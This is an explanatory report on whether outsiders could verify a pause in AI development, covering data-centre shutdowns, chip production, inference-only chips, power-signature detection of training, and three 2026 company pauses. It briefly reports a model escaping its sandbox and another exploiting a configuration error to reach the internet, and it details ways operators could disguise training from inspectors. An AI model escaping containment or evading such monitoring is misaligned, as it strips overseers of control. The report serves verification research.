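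Given these times, checks on a construction pause can be fairly slow and still be useful. Between October 2025 and June 2026, Colossus 2 grew from 239 to 946 MW, or about 90 MW a month. A builder who worked at that exceptional pace and escaped notice for three months would add about 270 MW, which is the size of a large data centre but less than 2% of the capacity on Epoch AI's list. The risk is greatest at sites that are almost finished when the pause begins, because the owner may need only a few weeks of indoor work to start using them.

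A dark site could restart much faster. Its chips, cooling and power supply are already in place, so the operator has to switch them on in the right order and replace whatever fails. After a short shutdown, this would probably take between a few hours and a few days. Texas law is some indirect evidence for that estimate. As Kern notes, it requires large new customers to accept being cut off in a grid emergency. They would find that hard to manage if every restart took weeks. After months without power or maintenance, a restart might take weeks.

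An operator determined to cheat could evade occasional thermal imaging by shutting the data centre down whenever a satellite was due to pass over. To rule this out, observers would need images taken at unpredictable times or continuous power readings.

An agreement could also slow a restart by requiring the owner to remove equipment that takes a long time to replace. ERCOT's audit has a category for items with a delivery time of at least 18 months, which often include large transformers. If the owner removed the transformers at a substation, outsiders could see from above that they were gone, and the site could not draw its full power from the grid until the owner found replacements. The owner could bring in gas turbines instead, as at Colossus 2, but outsiders could see those arrive.

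## Can outsiders confirm that AI chip production has stopped?

A few companies make nearly all the chips used in AI data centres. Outsiders would soon notice if a whole chip factory closed, but they would find it much harder to tell if a factory had stopped making AI chips and was still making other kinds.

### From lithography machine to server

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon discs called wafers. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it sells about 50 a year. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an opinion piece in Mint, so a delivery is hard to hide.

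The machines go to a chip factory, or fab, where a wafer goes through hundreds of steps over about three months. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has no fab of its own and relies mainly on the Taiwanese company TSMC. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply it with data quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists only three producers of HBM. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step too, and according to the same paper, no other company can match its scale or the share of its chips that work. Finally, electronics companies build the packaged chips into servers.

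The shares below are approximate and refer to 2025.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where a stop would appear | How often outsiders get figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (all) | Company accounts, Dutch customs data | Quarterly, monthly |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (90%), Samsung, Intel | TSMC's sales figures | Monthly, within ten days |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (over half), Samsung, Micron | South Korean export figures | Three times a month |
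| Advanced packaging | TSMC (most) | Taiwan's memory imports, orders for packaging machines | Monthly, quarterly |
| Servers | Foxconn (40%, by its own estimate), Quanta, Wistron | Company sales, US import data | Monthly |

These figures arrive quickly enough to be useful even in a pause of a few months, but most of them cover more than AI chips. TSMC attributed a little under a fifth of its 2025 revenue to AI processors, and the share has probably grown since. If it stopped making them and sold nothing else in their place, its monthly sales would fall by about that share. But its monthly sales also fell by nearly 18% between May and June 2025, during the AI boom, so one month's drop would be weak evidence of a halt.

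High-bandwidth memory is a better indicator, because AI processors use nearly all of it and phones use almost none. If South Korean shipments of it to Taiwan's packaging plants collapsed and stayed low for several months, TSMC would probably no longer be making AI chips in the usual way. Customs categories mix this memory with other kinds, so outsiders should expect the recorded shipments to fall steeply but not to zero.

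A halt in sales of lithography machines says little about chips. The machines already in fabs can go on printing for many years.

A complete shutdown would show up at once in electricity use, since TSMC consumes roughly 8% of Taiwan's power. The drop would be smaller if the owner wanted to be able to restart, because an idle fab still has to filter its air and keep its machines cool and under vacuum. These systems use something like half of a fab's power. If TSMC closed only its AI lines, the change might be too small for anyone but the company and its power supplier to notice.

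Outsiders at least know where to look for AI chip production. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a fab for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build secretly today. A uranium enrichment plant, by contrast, can fit inside an ordinary-looking building.

### China's own production

China has tried harder than any other country to build the whole AI chip supply chain at home. Export controls stop its largest chipmaker, SMIC, from buying EUV lithography machines, so SMIC uses an older kind to make AI processors for Huawei. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components.

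Outsiders disagree about how many AI chips China makes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports an estimate that a change in American policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million Nvidia H200 chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese fabs were expected to make in 2026. That puts the fabs' expected output of such chips below about 500,000. In 2025, an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while some private estimates were several times higher.

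The gap is so wide because the most important numbers are known only inside the factory. Suppose a fab devotes 5,000 wafers a month to AI processors, each wafer holds 80 processors, and each finished chip uses two. If 20% of the processors work, the fab makes enough for 480,000 chips a year, and if 40% work, it makes enough for 960,000. Satellite images show how big the fab is, and foreign customs records show which machines it has imported, but neither shows how the owner divides the wafers between phone chips and AI chips or how many processors fail.

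SMIC publishes the share of its capacity that it uses each quarter. But this is an average over all its plants, most of which make older chips, so the company could close its AI lines without changing the figure much. Huawei isn't listed on a stock exchange and reports even less. Outsiders could therefore confirm a halt in Taiwan with more confidence than in China. This matters less for now because Chinese output is small. Fithian says the whole of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

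### A moratorium and a hardwired pause

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat computing hardware as the main point where governments could halt AI. They write that plans to do so generally limit access to large numbers of advanced chips or monitor how the chips are used. A moratorium on making new AI chips is the bluntest way to limit access. *How to Catch a GPU* presents it as a worst-case measure that is feasible because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers.

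Barnett and colleagues distinguish restrictions on training, post-training and inference. A chip moratorium limits the growth of all three activities, including uses that nobody wants to stop, without ending any of them.

The second proposal tries to be more selective. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, two of its authors, described the plan to Nautilus. With the economist Barry Eichengreen, they also wrote the opinion piece in Mint, which appeared in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. The plan has four parts:

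1. Fabs stop producing chips that can train frontier models.
2. Governments find and register the vast majority of the training-capable chips that already exist, and inspectors check that nobody is training on them.
3. Fabs produce inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. They could also refuse to run any model that had not passed a safety review.
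4. As the new chips arrive, owners phase out the old ones.

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the difference between training chips and inference chips is less obvious than their names suggest. During inference, a chip reads the model's weights without changing them. During training, it also has to calculate how each weight should change, store many intermediate results, exchange them rapidly with other chips, and write the new weights back. A designer can omit or severely limit the features needed for those extra steps.

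The most extreme version builds the model's weights into the circuit, so they can't be changed. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes such a chip from Taalas, which runs one model at about ten times the speed of an ordinary AI chip. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that these chips have had limited commercial appeal because developers replace their models so quickly. A long pause would remove that problem.

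Holliday speaks of a stop of "maybe 10 years", and the opinion piece of "a decade or more". Both figures depend on the assumption that the United States and China each want to pause if they can be confident that the other is pausing. The plan also needs a thorough census of existing chips and strict monitoring of fabs, and it relies on cheating being a very large undertaking. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. According to the opinion piece, a significantly better model would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. An owner would have to pretend for all that time that the chips were doing something else.

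The assumption about hardware is the most doubtful at present. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years to develop. It says that some of today's inference chips could probably be adapted for training without much effort, and cites a case involving Amazon's Inferentia chip. Some designs may be too inflexible to adapt, but a government or company that wanted to train would work hard to get around the limits.

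Reinforcement learning poses another difficulty because much of its computation is inference, done as the model attempts tasks. If inference-only chips could load any weights, a developer could use them for the attempts and update the model on a small number of old chips. Restricting the inference-only chips to approved models would prevent this, since each update produces a new, unapproved model. But an approved model could still generate text for training a different one.

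The plan also leaves existing models running. Barnett and colleagues point out that if dangerous systems already exist, governments need to control inference, and measures aimed at training matter less. A model that can find software flaws could do so on an inference-only chip, and probably faster. Eichengreen and colleagues themselves object that the companies whose models received approval could become monopolists unless regulators prevented it.

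### Idle plants and changed products

Both proposals would leave most of the world's fabs working, since nobody is suggesting a halt to phone or car chips. The same lithography machines can print phone processors, inference-only chips and training-capable chips. TSMC makes Taalas's chips, for example, and Taalas says that only two of their many layers differ between AI models.

A moratorium on AI chip production would leave some plants idle. The lines that stack high-bandwidth memory and package it with processors would have few other uses, and their suppliers would lose orders. Outsiders could see this in export figures and company accounts without anyone's permission. A halt in production of the processors themselves would be harder to confirm, because TSMC would probably sell the spare capacity to phone makers.

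Until inference-only chips were ready, the hardwired pause would have the same effect as a moratorium, and AI packaging lines would empty. Once the new chips went into production, the lines would fill again. Exports, revenue and power use could return to their old levels, and outsiders couldn't tell from these figures whether the chips could train a model. Outside evidence would therefore be strongest in the first years and much weaker for the rest of the decade.

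To tell one AI chip from another, outsiders would need more specific evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | Does it need consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | Which operations a chip can perform | Yes, from the designer or the fab |
| Public accounts and customs data | Roughly how many chips a company sells, and where | No |
| Detailed sales records | Who bought each type | Yes, or a court order |
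| A chip bought on the open market | What that chip can do | No |
| Chips that inspectors pick at random from the line | What the line is making | Yes |

Outsiders have learned who made a chip, and with what technology, by buying it and opening it. In 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a processor that SMIC had made with more advanced technology than many outsiders expected. In 2024 it opened one of Huawei's AI chips and found that TSMC had made the processor inside, although export controls barred TSMC from supplying it to Huawei. Neither Huawei nor its suppliers had agreed to the examinations.

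This method works only for chips that are sold. Google keeps many of its AI chips in its own data centres, and a military programme would keep all of its chips. A cheating seller could also sell genuine inference-only chips to the public and send chips that can also train models to a favoured customer.

Random samples from the production line would solve the second problem. If 1% of a line's chips were secretly capable of training, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such chip 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At a factory making ten million chips a year, 1% is 100,000, about the number that Fithian thinks trained Astra. If the share were 0.1%, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips for the same confidence. They would also need a reliable test of whether a chip could be made to train, and the Inferentia case suggests that the manufacturer's description would not be enough.

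Governments could make a pause easier to confirm by permitting only chips that look different in trade data. Some inference chips keep the model's weights on the processor and use no high-bandwidth memory. If a pause allowed only those chips, there would be very little need for this memory, and outsiders could treat its continued production as a warning. However, these chips hold much less data, so running a large model takes many of them.

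An idle fab also takes longer to resume making training-capable chips than one that has switched to inference-only chips. After a power cut during the Texas freeze of February 2021 shut Samsung's fab in Austin, the company needed about six weeks to get back to nearly normal production. New wafers would then take three months to pass through a leading-edge fab, before packaging and assembly. A fab already making inference-only chips could skip the first six weeks, load a different design and have training-capable processors about three months later.

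### How long better algorithms would allow

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. According to the opinion piece in Mint, the length of the hardwired pause depends on how fast this happens, but the piece doesn't give a rate. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months.

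At that rate, after about four and a half years, a run that now takes 100,000 chips would need only 1,000 to finish in the same time. (A hundredfold reduction takes 6.6 halvings.) Hiding 1,000 chips is much easier than hiding 100,000. If efficiency doubled every 18 months instead, the same change would take ten years.

A pause might well slow the gains that much, because researchers test new methods by training models, and they would have fewer chips for this. This calculation is also for a copy of Astra, and a model well beyond Astra would need more. But ten years looks optimistic unless the pause also restricts research on algorithms, which Barnett and colleagues think may prove necessary. Outsiders would find such restrictions far harder to check than a fab.

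### Why a halt acts slowly

If every fab stopped making AI chips tomorrow, data centres would keep receiving them for months. Wafers already in the fabs would take up to three months to finish, and packaging, assembly and installation would add more time. After that, the number of chips would fall very gradually.

Epoch AI's list of 96 data centres, which together have room for 15.1 GW of computing equipment, gives a rough idea of how many AI chips exist. If they all hold 810 to 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, as the two Colossus sites do, together they hold 12 to 18 million. Counting smaller data centres would raise the total.

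The stock is also young. Estimates based on chip sales suggest that the world's AI computing capacity has roughly tripled each year since 2022. If so, about two-thirds of it is less than a year old and nearly nine-tenths is less than two. Cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years for accounting purposes, but a chip can work for longer. In a pause, owners would have a strong reason to keep old chips running, since they couldn't buy better ones.

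Some existing chips would break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year. The true loss was probably smaller, because a restart or a repair fixes many faults.

The next table applies this 9% to a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents. It compares the stock with a training run that uses 100,000 chips for six months, which is Fithian's estimate for Astra. If each of those newer chips does the work of two and a half H100s, such a run takes 125,000 H100-equivalents for a year.

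| Years after production ends | H100-equivalents still working | Astra-sized runs they could complete in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 million | 120 |
| 5 | 9.4 million | 75 |
| 10 | 5.8 million | 47 |

A decade after the last chip left the factory, even if owners reserved nine-tenths of their chips for customers, the rest could complete four or five such runs a year. Companies could therefore keep training models like today's under a moratorium on chip production alone, but their computing capacity would stop growing. If capacity would otherwise have tripled every year, a company that expected nine times as many chips in two years would have about as many as it has now. The biggest planned runs would become impossible or take much longer.

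A production halt could also help a separate pause on training last longer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that have both paused, with one six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumes work as soon as the pause begins, it needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped, which gives the leader that long to find out and respond. The model assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so if the trailing country waits two years to start, the same secret effort takes only 5.74 months. Under Gan's assumed costs and benefits, the agreement can no longer sustain itself after about 19 months.

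If chip production instead ends when the pause begins, and capacity levels off six months later, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 12.6 months, which doesn't shrink any further. These numbers are illustrative and depend on both countries keeping to the halt. Still, based on them, governments planning a pause of several years seem to have good reason to halt chip production too, even though they would see little benefit in the first few months.

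### How accurately anyone can count chips

The hardwired pause requires a count of existing chips, and Fithian is optimistic that one can be made. Chips are expensive, so they leave records when a factory makes them, when a dealer sells them, and when a business deducts their cost from its taxes. An American company that hid a $10 million purchase from the tax authorities would miss out on a large tax saving. But tax records are confidential, so a foreign government could use them only if the American government shared them. They are also less useful for counting chips at a state laboratory that pays no tax.

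Smuggling gives some idea of how wrong a count of AI chips can be. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Huawei obtained TSMC's processors differently, through a company that had ordered them as if for itself. TSMC knew exactly how many it had made but apparently didn't know who would end up with them. Outside estimates of how many it delivered start at about two million.

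Counts based on production are therefore fairly accurate for the world but much less accurate for a single country. The world total may be all that outsiders need to confirm a halt in production. To confirm that a ban on training is being followed, they also have to know who has the chips, and small errors matter. A census that missed 2% of 15 million H100-equivalents would leave out 300,000, slightly more than Astra's training used on the assumptions above. An evader would still have to gather those chips in one place and power them.

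*The Closing Window* (2026) advises governments to start identifying stockpiles now, at home and abroad, and to discourage direct sales to small buyers, because chips scattered among many owners are harder to bring under control later. It also proposes that new AI chips report their location and stop working if they can't. A moratorium would rule this out, because it would leave only existing chips, most of which have no such mechanism. Under the hardwired pause, new chips would eventually replace these, and governments could require the new ones to include the mechanism.

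## Can outsiders tell that training or research has stopped while the computers keep running?

A developer can stop training without switching off any chips. AI chips are expensive and lose value quickly, so the operator will normally give them other work, such as answering customers' requests, and the site will keep drawing a lot of power.

Power use may fall a little when training stops, because training tends to keep chips busier than inference does. But large sites use only 60–80% of their capacity on average, so a fall from 80% to 70% could easily be ordinary variation. To tell whether training has stopped, observers need to know how power use varies from second to second, or what data the chips are sending one another.

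### The rhythm of training

In pre-training, thousands of chips work in sync. Each chip runs the model forwards on its own share of the data to make predictions, then backwards to calculate how each weight should change. The chips then combine their results, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. They draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. Because they do this together, the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which calculation takes up 55–80% of each cycle and power then drops by about 30%. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained its Llama 3 models.

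Inference doesn't keep all the chips in step. Requests arrive at irregular times, a chip may process one customer's prompt while it generates another's answer, and separate copies of the model run independently. Across thousands of chips, the ups and downs in activity partly cancel out.

Training and inference differ even more in the traffic between chips. Suppose each group of 128 chips runs a copy of a model with a trillion weights. In training, each group has to share its proposed changes to the weights with every other group. At two bytes per weight, that is 2 terabytes per step, or 200 gigabytes a second if a step takes ten seconds. In inference, a group sends out only text. Even 100,000 words a second is only about 0.6 megabytes a second, less than 1/300,000 of the training traffic. These numbers are illustrative, and the gap is narrower for models that produce video. It is also shrinking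 as developers learn to train with less frequent exchanges.

Whether anyone can use these differences depends on where they can put an instrument.

| Instrument | What it records | Could it tell pre-training from inference? | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal satellite | Surface temperature, at intervals of hours or days | No | Anyone who buys the images |
| Ordinary electricity meter | Energy used, often in 15-minute totals | No | The electricity supplier |
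| Fast meter on the site's supply | Power, at least twice a second | Probably, if nothing smooths the supply | A grid operator, or an inspector at the site boundary |
| Network switches | Traffic between chips | Probably | The site's operator, or an inspector inside |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Current, thousands of times a second or more | Yes, in laboratory tests | An inspector inside |
| Counters built into the chip | Power, temperature, memory use and so on | Yes, in laboratory tests | The site's operator |

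Satellites can't detect a one-second cycle because roofs and cooling water warm and cool far too slowly to follow it. Ordinary meters average it away. Kimpson and colleagues found that their method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Grid operators have some instruments that fast, though mostly on the main transmission network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests recognising large training runs by the number of chips involved, their steady high use and their patterns of communication, but these would be measured indoors, at the chips or the network switches.

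Even a grid operator with a fast meter would have trouble confirming a pause. Large power swings can damage grid equipment, so data centres increasingly smooth them with batteries or other storage, and Nvidia has built storage into its newer server racks. A site with good smoothing may show no regular power swings while it trains. A steady power draw is weak evidence that training has stopped, although clear, regular swings would be fairly good evidence that it hasn't.

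### Tests of the method

To find the rhythm in a site's power use, Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar. They cut a five-minute recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measured how strongly the power pulsed at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. A real training run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so a program looks for a path through the frames that follows a strong pulse without jumping about:

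score = (strength of the pulse along the path − total size of the jumps) ÷ number of frames

The method counts a score above a set threshold as training. When the operator did not try to hide training, it detected at least 96% of training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the recordings of permitted work. The best disguise the team found hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method still caught 87% of the disguised runs. In a small test on a real chip, a model trained with this disguise needed 93% more computation to learn as much.

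The study simulated all of its power recordings. The team based the training simulation on published measurements, but designed the inference simulation itself and hasn't checked it against real recordings. The team also warns that some permitted work, such as running a model through a large batch of test questions, has a regular cycle. A developer that had stopped training might well give its spare chips that kind of work and set off a false alarm.

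Researchers have taken measurements only on individual chips and small groups of them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of the counters built into Nvidia chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe round the power cable of one Nvidia H200. Both teams gave labelled examples of training, inference and other work to a program, then tested how well it sorted new ones. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe but gave the program only examples of permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different.

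| Study | Test conditions | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, up to eight chips at a time, one reading a second | 98.2% of all work classified correctly | 43–87% on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one chip, 17 language models | 97% of all work classified correctly | 48–88% detected for the hardest of four disguises, at least 98% with an extra rule |
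| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one chip, one small model | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged | At least 99.9% flagged |

These results are better than many people expected in 2024, when *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that classifying work by its power use would probably be difficult if a state tried to cheat. It added that the task could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would let them record what permitted work looks like on the actual chips. Kimpson's experiment tests this idea.

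Kimpson's method doesn't require inspectors to guess how somebody might disguise training. It caught all 188 hidden episodes in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds. But the program learns from recordings of permitted work, which must be complete and contain only permitted work. When Kimpson left out recordings of an idle chip, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were making the recordings, the program could learn to accept training and never raise an alarm.

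There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about three false alarms a second. If each lasted ten seconds and they were independent, about 30 chips would be in alarm at any moment. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could ignore scattered alarms and look for thousands together. They would first need a better estimate of the false alarm rate than one alarm on one chip can give.

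Hiding training usually makes it slower. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so a three-month run would take between four and ten months. The slowdown helps if a pause is meant to stop a developer from advancing quickly.

All of these chip-level measurements require someone inside the building, and the counters are only as trustworthy as whoever controls the software that reads them. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company doesn't usually control that company's systems, so the cloud company could read the counters itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could therefore probably check some of their tenants' training pauses already. But a rival might not accept their word, because they have invested heavily in those tenants and their contracts may forbid them to publish what they learn.

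### Accounting for every chip

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) suggests supplementing classification with a register, kept by the operator, of everything its chips do. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the registered work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. They would then check whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden training run.

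A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes roughly 7 million. To rule out one such run in a month, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the site's chip time. To rule out a run spread over ten months, they would have to account for more than 99%.

One might hope to do this from the electricity bill, since every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why it doesn't work well. The energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. A cheat can do the declared work cheaply, let the inspector assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else:

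hidden operations ≤ ((highest − lowest cost of a declared operation) × declared operations + spare overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

If a declared operation could use anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden one used 0.8, hidden work could amount to half the declared work before counting any overhead. The chip's top speed also limits how much work can be hidden. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the three researchers calculate that a power record alone could, in the worst case, leave room for hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. They showed that a cheater could hide at least 41%.

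If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator accepted several other restrictions, the figure would fall to 5.9%. Even that is a lot at a large site. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if the same share applied to 100,000 of them, the hidden work in a month could reach:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million seconds × 0.059 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

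Power records are therefore much better at showing what kind of work chips are doing than how much.

Scher and Thiergart's more promising idea is to restrict the cables between chips. Inspectors would let groups of, say, 128 chips keep fast connections among themselves but allow only slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text but not the huge amounts of data that chips exchange during training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's March 2026 *Summary* of the work points out that monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to spread training over many small ones. The cable limits are meant to obstruct that too, though better methods of distributed training would make them less effective.

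### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

All these methods work best on pre-training, but developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts at tasks are inference. A model practising on a programming problem does the same calculations as one solving it for a customer.

By a rough calculation, writing attempts can take up most of the chip time. Rahman and Tajdari note that running a model backwards takes about twice as many operations as running it forwards. Writing one word of an attempt takes one unit of computation and learning from that word takes three (one forwards and two backwards), so attempts make up a quarter of the operations. But chips usually write text much less efficiently than they train, because they spend most of their time fetching weights from memory. If writing is a fifth as efficient as training, attempts take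 up five-eighths of the chip time. If the developer also discards half of the attempts before learning from them, writing attempts takes up 77% of the chip time.

The attempts also lack the one-second rhythm. Some take seconds and others take hours, and the model often has to wait while ordinary processors run its code. Developers can run the attempts on one set of chips and the learning on another. The first set would then look like chips busy serving customers, and only the second would show signs of training.

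The accuracy figures above therefore provide very little evidence about reinforcement learning. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp included it among their examples of training, and Kimpson tested only simpler kinds. To recognise it, an inspector would have to find out where the answers go, which sensors on the power supply can't show. The work is ordinary inference if the answers go to customers, and training if they go to a grader and are then used to update the weights.

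### Three pauses in 2026

This is a practical problem, because three of the pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 were largely about reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's pause was the first, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. On 18 August the company said that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. In its September post *Path to Astra*, it disclosed that this run had restarted on 28 August.

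Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August. It had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) quoted the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training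 environment*.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company declared | Two-week pause of deployment-focused reinforcement learning, largest planned run on hold | Pause of higher-risk training environments, halt to outside hacking tests | Pause of training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models |
| What the wording left out | Pre-training, other reinforcement learning, customer use | Pre-training, lower-risk environments, customer use | Less capable models, customer use, possibly pre-training |
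| Independent evidence that the work stopped | None known | None known | None known |
| Could outsiders date the end? | Only from OpenAI's later statement | No, "several weeks" gives no date | Only from OpenAI, 22 days late |

For those 22 days, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought the September pause was still in force. A rival who had held back in response would have waited three times as long as OpenAI did. Nobody outside could have noticed the restart, because the same buildings drew power throughout and OpenAI had kept releasing products, including GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, two days before training resumed.

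The wording of the September pause is also unclear. If "with tool-use" applies to training as well as inference, pre-training may never have stopped, because a model doesn't use tools while it is learning to predict text. OpenAI's account of what it resumed mentions only reinforcement learning and internal inference, which fits that reading but doesn't prove it. Even outsiders who could see every chip would still have needed to ask OpenAI what the pause covered.

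Independent reviewers were looking at OpenAI's systems around this time, but their review dealt with security earlier in the year and is not evidence that training stopped. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published the results of this pilot review on 22 October. They had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and said they hadn't verified the company's repairs.

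The pauses probably happened. OpenAI had to admit it couldn't contain its own models, and many employees would have known if the work had carried on. The September pause is the most believable of the three because it covered internal use of the best models, so engineers across the company should have noticed when they lost access. A pause of a few reinforcement learning environments might be visible only to the team that runs them.

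Anthropic's present delay to pre-training would be easier to check with instruments, because pre-training has the clearest rhythm in its power use. Some of these readings may already exist, because Anthropic uses the original Colossus data centre, which belongs to a competitor, SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI might be able to tell from the power supply whether large-scale pre-training had started there, but not whether it had started at Anthropic's other sites.

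### Research without large training runs

A pause on training alone would leave researchers free to look for better algorithms, so governments might want to restrict research too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check that these restrictions were working. Scher works at MIRI, which argues that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and the paper starts from a draft treaty by MIRI researchers.

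Scher's paper is a survey of ideas, with no experiments. Scher collected possible checks from other fields and from knowledge of how AI research works, and kept the 28 that seemed most promising. He considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or other small groups working on their own. He sorts the checks by target and ranks them informally by cost and benefit.

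| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI programs that review code, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training code, checks on what people ask AI systems to do |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Better security for algorithms, data and model weights |

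Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One is a public declaration by world leaders that secret AI research is a serious offence. Most of the others need access that states or companies would have to grant. Outsiders could use intelligence gathering and whistleblowers without an agreement, and Scher thinks these would be the best ways to find secret projects.

The paper cites earlier work by Peter Barnett on the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much computation in about four days. They fit in a single server that draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as an electric car charging at home. Scher calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable, though the paper doesn't analyse the question in detail. The world has an estimated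 15 million H100-equivalents, enough for nearly two million such clusters.

Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most important innovations bring their full benefit only on large models. A secret research group would eventually want to test its ideas on more chips, which would make the group easier to find. Scher therefore puts high value on reviewing the code of every training run at monitored data centres. Someone who had secretly found a better algorithm couldn't use it there without revealing it, though they could still use it at a site nobody knew about.

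A ban would also reduce the number of people who try. Scher guesses that if frontier AI research became a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months. If progress were proportional to effort, a fall to 10% would lengthen that to nearly seven years. Progress would probably slow by less, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas.

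They could also hand much of the work to AI systems, which would make research hardest to check. A secret project now needs both chips and skilled people, who are scarce (perhaps tens of thousands worldwide) and may reveal it. An AI system that can do research needs only chips, and anyone who has its weights can copy it. Its work is inference, so on a power meter it looks like a model helping a customer write software.

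To tell the two apart, someone has to examine what the model is doing. Scher suggests having automated classifiers screen every request and answer on monitored chips and pass only suspicious ones to people. AI companies already screen for other forbidden uses in a similar way. Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list, but that it would be hard to prove to inspectors that the screening covered everything. Monitoring an AI system does raise fewer objections than monitoring a person.

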